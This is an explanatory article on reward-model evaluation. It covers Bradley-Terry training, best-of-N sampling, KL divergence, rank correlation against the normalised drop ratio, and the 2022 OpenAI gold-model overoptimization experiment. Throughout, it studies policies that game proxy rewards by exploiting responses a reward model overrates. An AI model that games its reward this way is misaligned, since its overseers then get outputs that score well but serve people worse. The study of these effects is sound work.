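# Evaluating reward models against a gold reward model: rank correlation and best-of-N tests

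## Reward models and the use of a larger model in place of human judgment

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much a person would approve of the response. Developers of language models use these scores where they need far more judgments than people could supply, chiefly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can be wrong about what people approve of, so developers need to evaluate it before they build on it. In one common method, researchers use a larger or better reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of human judgment and measure how closely the model being tested, called the proxy, agrees with it. They measure agreement by rank correlation, which compares how the two models order the same responses, or by the gold score of the response that the proxy picks out of N.

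### Learning a score from comparisons

Common practice is to ask people for a choice and not for a mark. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers fit the reward model to many such picks. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for the whole response. To connect numbers with picks they use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

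P(labeller picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the scores are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller picks A is about 0.73. Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual pick. If the labeller picked A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picked B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the next training step pushes the two scores towards each other. With a gap of 3, the two losses would be 0.05 and 3.05, so the loss from a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence. A gap of 1 fits best when about 73 labellers in 100 would pick A.

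The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves its prediction unchanged. The two responses in a comparison always answer the same prompt, so the loss doesn't relate scores on different prompts. The comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If a cake recipe scores 4 and a proof scores 2, that doesn't make the recipe the better answer, because the scores are informative about responses to the same prompt and perhaps only about those.

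### Selecting answers and training a policy

In this literature, the language model that produces the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This multiplies the compute needed for an answer, and Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

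Developers also train the policy on the scores. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. PPO keeps each adjustment small and repeats the process with new responses from the updated policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes it as updating the policy directly on the preference pairs. A reward model can still label those pairs in place of people.

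Optimization moves the policy away from its starting point, and researchers measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they sample responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy always gives one answer that the old policy gave one time in fifty, the divergence on that prompt is ln 50, or 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Best-of-N also has a KL divergence, even though no weights change, because the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary samples. During PPO training, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalize text that the original policy would very rarely have produced.

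### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

That penalty guards against overoptimization, where pushing the proxy score higher past some point makes true quality worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote the popular version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy score, on new prompts as well as old, but that score is an imperfect measure of true quality.

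*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a policy answers a prompt with answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because 40% of the proxy score comes from an irrelevant feature that answer 3 has a lot of.

Draw pairs of different answers from this policy, and the proxy orders about 92% of them correctly, since answer 3 hardly ever turns up. By the usual test it is a good reward model. Best-of-N selection with the same proxy gives these averages:

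| N | Proxy score of the selected answer | True quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

True quality peaks at N = 4, while the proxy score keeps rising with N. From N = 19 onwards, the selected answers are worse on average than answers sampled without selection. A policy trained with PPO on this proxy without restraint would eventually give answer 3 every time, at a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the initial policy. With real language models, nobody can list all the possible responses, so nobody knows in advance which ones are equivalent to answer 3.

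### Why human labels run short

A developer choosing a reward model wants to know how much people would like the responses produced after optimization, but those responses do not exist yet. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the ultimate test as whether the reward model leads to a good language model at the end of RLHF. That test requires training and evaluating a new language model for every candidate, which the paper calls prohibitively expensive. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the trained policy turns out badly, the test also cannot show whether the fault lies in the reward model or in the policy training.

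The easier alternative is to measure accuracy on existing human comparisons, but those comparisons use responses from before the optimization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs. During optimization, the policy can find lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

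Fresh human labels on the new responses would settle the question, but collecting enough of them is too expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks.

The labels are also noisy. A label is best treated as a single random draw from the choices the whole population would make, as in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students independently labelled the same pairs of responses in Chinese, and their agreement was close to 80%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.58% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, a public preference dataset, and 47.77% in SHP, another dataset, which is close to chance. Such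 figures call for some caution, because labelling errors are hard to distinguish from minority preferences.

Because labels are noisy, estimating a win rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 2,400 of them. At Lambert's prices, one point on a curve of quality against optimization would cost between $2,400 and $24,000, and a study of ten reward models at ten levels of optimization would need a hundred such points.

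### The gold-model design

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense of human labelling by running the first large experiment in which a reward model replaced the labellers throughout. Later studies follow much the same steps.

1. Choose a reference model and freeze it. It will usually have learned from human preferences at some earlier stage, but from here on its score counts as the truth. It should be more capable than the proxies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters serves as gold for the smaller policies and proxies, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano takes over for the larger ones for this reason.

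2. Let the reference label pairs. The researchers sample responses from the starting policy, score them with the gold model and mark the higher-scoring response of each pair as preferred. They can also draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so that close pairs sometimes go the wrong way, as they do with people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used both versions with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The random draw changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels.

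3. Train the proxies on those labels. Here the researchers vary whatever they want to study, such as the size of the proxy, the number of labels or the training method. The proxies of Aouad and colleagues had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

4. Optimize against each proxy, by best-of-N or by training the policy, and keep the gold model out of the process.

5. Score the resulting responses with the gold model. Reward scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores until the starting policy averages zero. Aouad and colleagues measure gains from the average on each prompt, which also removes the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves open. Repeating the step at several strengths of optimization gives a curve of gold score against KL divergence.

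After step 3, a researcher can also check how closely the proxy's ordering of held-out responses matches the gold ordering, using rank correlation or pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs that the proxy orders as the gold model does). These measures take almost no compute compared with steps 4 and 5, so it matters a great deal whether they predict the outcome.

The gold model is deliberately more capable than the proxy. A reward model of modest size can't capture everything people respond to in a text, and pairing a small proxy with a large gold model roughly reproduces that limitation. If the proxy matched the gold model perfectly, there would be nothing to overoptimize. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point that when the proxy is nearly aligned with the gold model, methods for preventing overoptimization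 have little error left to correct.

Agreement with the gold model does not show that the gold model itself is accurate. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that also overrates them will look accurate, and a policy that pads its answers will look successful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a gold model trained on Reddit votes on stories and describes it as a learned anchor rather than an established measure of human writing quality.

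### Other kinds of reference

Researchers sometimes use a strong existing reward model only to score the finished policies, with proxies that learned from some other source. The Wasserstein paper does this in two side experiments, which use ready-made reward models as proxies. For its main benchmark, the gold model instead labels 20,000 pairs and the proxy trains on them. When the gold model supplies the labels, it defines the task, so a proxy that disagrees with it has failed to learn that task. When the gold model only scores the finished policies, the two models may disagree simply because they learned from people with different preferences, and the experiment gives no reason to think the gold model is the one that is right.

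Tasks with checkable answers do not need a learned judge. Researchers can check a mathematics answer against the known result, or run a program's unit tests, and then see whether the reward model scores correct responses above incorrect ones. Frick and colleagues built half of their benchmark this way, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, preferred tests of correctness partly because human preferences are subjective. However, most chatbot requests have no answer key, and a response with a correct result can still be unpleasant to read.

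Human votes are the closest of these references to the real target. The other half of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two anonymous language models. Such votes cover ordinary requests from thousands of people, but each applies only to the two responses compared. An optimized policy produces new responses, so someone has to collect new votes on them.

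## When rank correlation and best-of-N agree, and when they do not

A rank correlation depends on how a proxy ranks all the responses in a set, while best-of-N depends only on the response it ranks first. For some distributions of scores, a researcher can calculate one measure from the other, but for others a proxy can have a rank correlation of 0.94 and still pick the worst response every time. The worked examples here use invented numbers unless they name a study.

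### Measures that use the whole ranking

Take n responses to one prompt and rank them under each model, with rank 1 for the highest score. Spearman's rho, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, starts from the difference d between a response's two ranks. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. Because the formula squares the differences in rank, one response far out of place lowers rho more than several slightly out of place. Rho equals the Pearson correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. The Pearson coefficient measures how close points lie to a straight line.

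Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, counts pairs. A pair of responses is concordant if both models put the same one ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau's denominator is the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the number of concordant pairs divided by the same total, so without ties it equals (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 75%, and random guessing gives a tau of 0 and an accuracy of 50% on average. Reporting both therefore gives the same measurement on two scales. Rho is a separate measurement, though it usually rises and falls with tau.

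The conversion between accuracy and tau can fail when scores are tied. Suppose the gold order is A, B, C and the proxy scores them 8, 8 and 5. The proxy orders two pairs correctly and ties A and B. Its accuracy is 100% if the researcher drops tied pairs and 83% if a tie counts as half. Tau is 0.67 by the formula above. Tau-b, which replaces the denominator with √(u × v), gives 0.82. Here u is the number of pairs the gold model leaves untied, and v is the number the proxy leaves untied.

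Wen and colleagues use tau-b but describe ties as rare, because a reward model's score can take almost any value. Ties are common when a chat model is the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 mark four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks, and about 67% of the response pairs tied. It ordered 67.6% of the remaining pairs correctly, but its accuracy over all pairs was 55.2% when ties counted as half correct.

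### Measures that use only the selected response

The best-of-N gold score, averaged over prompts, is in the gold model's arbitrary units. Wen and colleagues turn it into a proportion with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (gold score after optimizing the proxy − initial gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold model − initial gold score)

A higher NDR is better, despite the word "drop" in its name. An NDR of 1 means the proxy did as well as the gold model would have, and 0 means no gain over the initial policy. A negative value means optimization made the responses worse.

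The NDR is a practical substitute for a stricter measure, which compares the policy with the best one possible within a given KL divergence. Nobody can compute that best policy, so Wen and colleagues use the policy they get by running the same optimizer with the same settings on the gold model. For best-of-N, this only requires the gold model to score the same N responses. For PPO, it requires another training run, and if that run goes badly, the NDR can exceed 1.

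Landesberg calls the same ratio "recovery", but papers can average it across prompts in different ways. Suppose the largest possible gain is 9 points on one prompt, where the proxy captures all of it, and 1 point on another, where it captures none. Averaging the two ratios gives 50%, while averaging the gains first and then dividing, as Landesberg does, gives 90%. Wen and colleagues average per-prompt ratios in their best-of-5 measure, but their NDR divides one average by another.

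### Three proxies on five responses

Suppose the gold model gives responses A, B, C, D and E scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Proxy's order | ρ | τ | Pairwise accuracy | Response selected | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.2 | 60% | E | −1 |
| A, E, D, C, B | 0 | −0.2 | 40% | A | 1 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% | B | 0.5 |

In the order E, A, B, C, D, response E is four places out and the others are one place out each, so Σd² is 16 + 4 = 20 and rho is 1 − 120/120 = 0. In the order A, E, D, C, B, response A is in its place, B and E are three places out, and C and D are one place out, so Σd² is again 20 and rho is again 0. Tau and accuracy are higher for the proxy that selects the worst response than for the one that selects the best.

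This is not a defect in tau. A developer labelling pairs for DPO might reasonably prefer the proxy with 60% accuracy, because every pair becomes training data, but one who shows users the top response should prefer the proxy with 40% accuracy.

The order B, A, C, D, E has one mistake, and how much it lowers the NDR depends on how far apart the gold scores are. If the gold scores are 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1, choosing B over A still gives an NDR of 0.8. If they are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, B's score is exactly average, so the NDR is 0. Rho, tau and accuracy are the same in both cases because they depend only on the order of the scores.

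### When the measures coincide

With two responses per prompt, ordering the pair correctly is the same as selecting the better response. Rho, tau and the NDR are therefore all 1 or all −1 on each prompt. With more responses, the measures rise and fall together only if the scores have some regularity.

The simplest such regularity is a joint normal distribution. Suppose the gold score G and the proxy score P of a policy's responses to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure each in standard deviations from its mean. Then

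G = rP + e

where e averages zero and is independent of P. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest P. This choice carries no information about e, so e still averages zero in the selected response. The expected gold gain is therefore r times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Selecting by the gold score itself would gain that maximum in full. The ratio of the two gains is r, so the NDR equals r at every N, provided the researcher averages the gains before dividing.

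The rank measures also depend only on r. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) collects the standard formulas for jointly normal data:

τ = (2/π) arcsin r

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2), for a large number of responses

Wen and colleagues compute the relationship between accuracy and noise numerically from the same assumptions. It also follows directly from the formula for tau: accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

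| r, which is also the NDR | Pairwise accuracy | τ | ρ | Gold gain at N = 16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 0.707 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.77 |

Under these assumptions, a proxy that orders only 60% of pairs correctly still captures 30% of the possible gain, and one that orders 75% correctly captures 71%. More samples can also make up for a weaker proxy. At N = 100, the proxy with 75% accuracy (r = 0.707) gains about 1.77 standard deviations, as much as the gold model gains at N = 16.

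If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal spread, the correlation is 0.707. Selection at N = 16 then raises the proxy score by 2.5 gold standard deviations and the gold score by 1.25. Half of the proxy gain is noise, because picking the highest proxy score tends to pick responses with high noise. Wen and colleagues call the ratio of gold to proxy reward the degree of overoptimization. Under these assumptions it equals r², whereas the NDR equals r. The gold score never falls as N grows, however noisy the proxy, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score rise and then fall.

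The number of responses per prompt also affects rho. At r = 0.707, the expected rho is 0.60 with five responses per prompt and 0.69 with 500, while the expected tau is 0.5 in both cases. Proxies with a rho of 0.60 in one study and 0.69 in another may therefore be equally good.

Real scores follow the joint-normal prediction, that the NDR equals r, fairly closely. Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts and measured each judge's within-prompt correlation with the reference labels (r) and the share of the possible gain it captured at N = 4 (the NDR). GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the gain. The figures were 0.47 and 44% for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.42 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.27 and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.23 and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. In all five cases, the NDR is within about six percentage points of r.

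The relationship between correlation and gain is less consistent in other data from the same paper. With GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1 Nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and captured 2% of the gain. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a correlation of 0.63 corresponded to 87% of the gain.

A larger N puts more weight on the highest proxy scores, which makes the test harder. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 responses per prompt and had five public reward models select from them, with Eurus-RM-7B as the gold model. It reports the average rho between each proxy and the gold model, and how often a random response beat the selected one on gold score. The predicted figures below come from applying the joint-normal formulas to the paper's values of rho.

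| Proxy and prompts | Average ρ | Random response wins, predicted | Random response wins, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large, harmlessness | 0.09 | 43% | 53% |
| SHP-XL, harmlessness | 0.14 | 39% | 46% |
| SHP-Large, AlpacaFarm | 0.29 | 29% | 30% |
| OASST, AlpacaFarm | 0.39 | 22% | 21% |
| SHP-XL, helpfulness | 0.50 | 16% | 15% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, AlpacaFarm | 0.62 | 10% | 3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, helpfulness | 0.75 | 5% | 1% |

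Rho predicts best-of-N results closely in the middle of the range but not at either end. RM-Mistral-7B selects better responses than its rho would predict, which suggests that it agrees with the gold model more at the top of the ranking than in the middle. On harmlessness prompts, SHP-Large has a slightly positive rho, but the responses it selects are no better than random ones.

### One exploit at the top of the ranking

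The joint-normal result depends on the expected gold score rising linearly with the proxy score, even at the highest proxy scores. Best-of-N selects from those highest scores, so if the relationship fails only there, best-of-N can select responses with low gold scores while the rank correlation barely changes.

Suppose a proxy ranks N responses perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. That response is N − 1 places out and each of the others is one place out. So Σd² = (N − 1)² + (N − 1) = N(N − 1), and

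ρ = 1 − 6/(N + 1)

The order E, A, B, C, D, which puts the worst response first and the rest in the correct order, is the case N = 5, where rho is 0. With the same error, rho is 0.65 at N = 16 and 0.94 at N = 100. Tau is 1 − 4/N and pairwise accuracy is 1 − 2/N, so accuracy is 98% at N = 100. If the scores were jointly normal, 98% accuracy would imply an NDR above 0.99. But with this error, best-of-N selects the worst response every time, so the NDR is −1 if the gold scores are symmetric around their mean.

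Conversely, a proxy that ranks the best response first and the rest in reverse order has a rho of −0.94 at N = 100 but an NDR of 1. At that N, even a very high or very low rho does not determine how good the selected response is.

An exploit is a type of response that the proxy badly overrates, such as answer 3 in the previous section's three-answer example. If a rare exploit makes up 1% of a policy's samples, a test set with five responses per prompt would include it for only about 5% of prompts, so it would hardly change the rank correlation averaged over the test prompts. With best-of-100, it would appear among the samples for 63% of prompts.

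Measures based on the proxy's first choice are more sensitive. Wen and colleagues include mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the gold rank of the proxy's first choice. A proxy that always puts the worst of 16 responses first scores 1/16. Landesberg reports how often the judge and the reference have the same first choice. Even these measures can miss an exploit if the test uses far fewer responses per prompt than the eventual selection does.

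### Mixing responses from different prompts

All the formulas so far compare responses to the same prompt. Pooling responses to many prompts and computing a single correlation can give a very different number.

In an example with two prompts and three responses to each, the gold scores are 1, 2, 3 on the first prompt and 11, 12, 13 on the second, and the proxy scores are 3, 2, 1 and 13, 12, 11. The proxy reverses the gold order within each prompt, so rho is −1 and best-of-3 always selects the worst response. When all six responses are ranked together, the squared rank differences sum to 16, so rho is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54, and the Pearson correlation of the raw scores is 0.95. Both correlations are positive because both models score every response to the second prompt above every response to the first, which outweighs their disagreement within each prompt, even though only the order within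 a prompt matters for selection.

Pooling can also make a good proxy look bad. If the proxy gives 11, 12, 13 on the low-scoring prompt and 1, 2, 3 on the high-scoring one, it selects the best response for both prompts, yet the pooled rho is −0.54. This can realistically happen with reward models because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores.

In Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5, differences between prompts inflated the correlation. Each response came with a label between 0 and 1 as the reference, though Landesberg describes these labels as proxies for true quality themselves. Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the labels. The correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the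 variance in the scores. Best-of-4 selection captured 21% of the possible gain, and GPT-5 picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

Landesberg also recalibrated the judges' scores with an increasing function, which moves them closer to the labels without reversing the order of any two responses. Averaged over the five judges, this raised the pooled correlation by about 23% but lowered the captured gain by 0.3 percentage points. A team that tuned its judge on pooled correlation would have recorded a clear improvement while selecting almost the same responses.

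Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change Spearman's rho if the function creates no new ties, so rho avoids the recalibration problem. The pooling error can still affect it, as the example with six responses shows. Computing the correlation within each prompt and then averaging over prompts, as Wen and colleagues do, fixes this.

Even a within-prompt measure depends on which responses are in the test. Landesberg's data included a fifth response to each prompt, which a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful. Adding it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%. GPT-5 was no better at telling the four serious responses apart. The captured gain rose because most of the available gain now came from avoiding the bad response. Any proxy that can recognize weak candidates will score higher on a test that includes them, and a developer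 who samples from a single good model will see less benefit than the test suggests.

### Correlations over responses, language models and reward models

Papers in this field use "rank correlation" for rankings of three kinds of object, and a high correlation for one kind does not imply a high correlation for the others.

When rank correlation is computed over responses to the same prompt, it measures how well a proxy orders the candidates it will have to choose from. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) computes Spearman's rho within each test prompt over 500 generated responses and reports 1 − ρ, so lower is better. It also reports the gold score of best-of-500 selection. Reporting both is sensible because the two measures can disagree, and each takes little compute once the gold model has scored the responses.

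Rank correlation can also be measured over whole language models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses AI judges to rank 22 language models and correlates the result with a human ranking. Each model's position is based on an average over many prompts, so a judge can rank models well and still be poor at selecting among responses to a single prompt.

Suppose model X's responses are on average 0.2 standard deviations better than model Y's, and a judge adds random noise with five times the spread of true quality within each model. The judge's scores then have a within-prompt correlation of about 0.2 with true quality, so under joint normality, selecting by those scores gives about a fifth of the best-of-N gain from selecting by true quality. Over 5,000 prompts the noise mostly cancels, and the judge ranks X above Y with a probability of about 97.5%. Averaging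 does not remove a consistent bias, so a judge biased toward Y's style may rank the two models wrongly and still pick well among the responses of either one. Landesberg therefore considers pooled correlations often appropriate for comparing models but rejects them for choosing responses.

Other studies rank reward models and use the correlation to evaluate a benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has 20 reward models each select from 16 responses per prompt. It then compares two rankings of the 20, one by benchmark score and one by the quality of the selected responses. A high rho means that the benchmark helps a developer choose among reward models, but not that any of them selects well, because the two rankings can match perfectly even if all 20 reward models are poor. With only 20 reward models, two unrelated rankings produce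 a rho between −0.45 and 0.45 about 95% of the time, so a moderate value is weak evidence that the rankings are related.

Wen and colleagues use rank correlation at two of these levels in one experiment. They compute it over five responses per prompt to grade each proxy, then over the proxies to test whether those grades predict the NDR.

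## The 2022 OpenAI experiment with a gold model in place of labellers

OpenAI had already seen overoptimization with human labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI used PPO to train a set of policies to summarize Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization the labellers liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

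Gao and colleagues wanted to know how that curve changes with the size of the reward model, the number of labels and the method of optimization. That meant measuring dozens of curves, too many for human labellers, so they used a gold model.

### Models, labels and scores

Gao and colleagues took the setting from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The prompts were instructions for a broad range of language tasks. Every policy and reward model belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the policies had first been trained on demonstrations written by people. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies, but left these out because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the trend.

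The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and the researchers held out 10% of the pairs for validation. They had also tried drawing the labels at random, as in the noisy version of the design, but got noisier results. Labels without noise do not show how close each pair was, so they give the proxy the wrong level of confidence. The researchers corrected for this afterwards by rescaling each proxy's scores to match the gold model's probabilities. This rescaling does not affect best-of-n selection. They expressed gold scores in standard deviations, with the initial policy's average at zero.

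In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers either optimized it with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, or left its weights unchanged and used best-of-n sampling.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a more efficient way to estimate best-of-n scores than drawing n new responses for every estimate. It involves drawing one large pool of responses, finding the response with the highest proxy score in every subset of size n, and averaging the gold scores of those responses. For example, a pool of four responses contains six pairs. The response with the highest proxy score in the pool ranks first in three pairs, the second-highest in two, the third-highest in one and the lowest in none. The best-of-2 estimate is therefore the average of the four gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The same pool gives an estimate for any n up to its size.

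Averaging over many prompts also matters, because results on a single prompt are erratic. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked answers whose proxy scores never fell as n rose, but whose gold scores fell and then rose. At n = 10 it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it picked an answer about tornadoes (−0.34), and at n = 30,000 it picked a definition of a pothole (0.55).

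### The KL divergence of best-of-n

To plot best-of-n and PPO on the same axis, Gao and colleagues needed the KL divergence of best-of-n. They used a formula that OpenAI had already used in the summarization work:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula with one short integral. Give each response a number u, the share of the policy's responses that the proxy scores lower. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the selected response, u lies below some value only if all n samples lie below it, which has probability uⁿ. The density of u for the selected response is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the factor by which selection multiplies the response's probability, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

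KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

Over selected responses, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. A policy that sampled only from the top 1/n of responses would have a divergence of exactly log n. For large n, best-of-n selects a response outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time, and its divergence is almost one nat lower. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000.

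The formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is exact only if the policy never produces the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a policy that gives two answers equally often. Selection can at most raise the probability of one answer from one half to 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

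Beirami and colleagues also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. At n = 60,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if every response has a probability below about 1 in 72 billion. An answer of several paragraphs easily meets that condition, but a short answer such as "A sponge" does not. The divergences in the 2022 experiment are therefore probably too high at large n on prompts with short answers.

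### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the square root of the KL divergence, which they called d. The square root makes sense if scores are roughly normal. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a shift of √(2K) standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues prove that if gold scores are normal, no policy within K nats of the initial one can raise the average gold score by more than this. The gain should therefore be roughly proportional to d early in optimization.

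The gold scores did rise this way at first and then fell. Two formulas fit them:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy and each method. The αd term gives the initial rise, and the term with β makes the score fall below the line αd. Since d² is the KL divergence, the best-of-n formula subtracts β for every nat of divergence.

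The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/2β, and the peak's height is α²/4β. A caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as α/2β, but that is the peak's position. The gold score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
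|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the largest possible gain. The peak is so flat that increasing n from 147 to 1,000 lowers the gold score by only 0.05, and the score would not return to zero until n reached about 24 million. A developer who stops at a few dozen samples would lose little with this proxy, whether that is before or after the peak.

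For PPO, the same steps give a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd. Because β is in the exponent, small changes in it move the peak considerably. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20 nats. If β falls to 0.35, the peak rises to 2.24 and moves to 41 nats.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by comparing how well several candidates fit and extrapolated. They had no theory that predicted them. The PPO formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which eventually grow roughly in proportion to d.

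### An advance prediction at n = 60,000

A good fit alone is weak evidence for a formula, because someone who tries many formulas on the same data will usually find one that fits. But Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, so they could not have picked it to suit later results. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula, with α and β fitted to the earlier data, predicted the new gold scores well.

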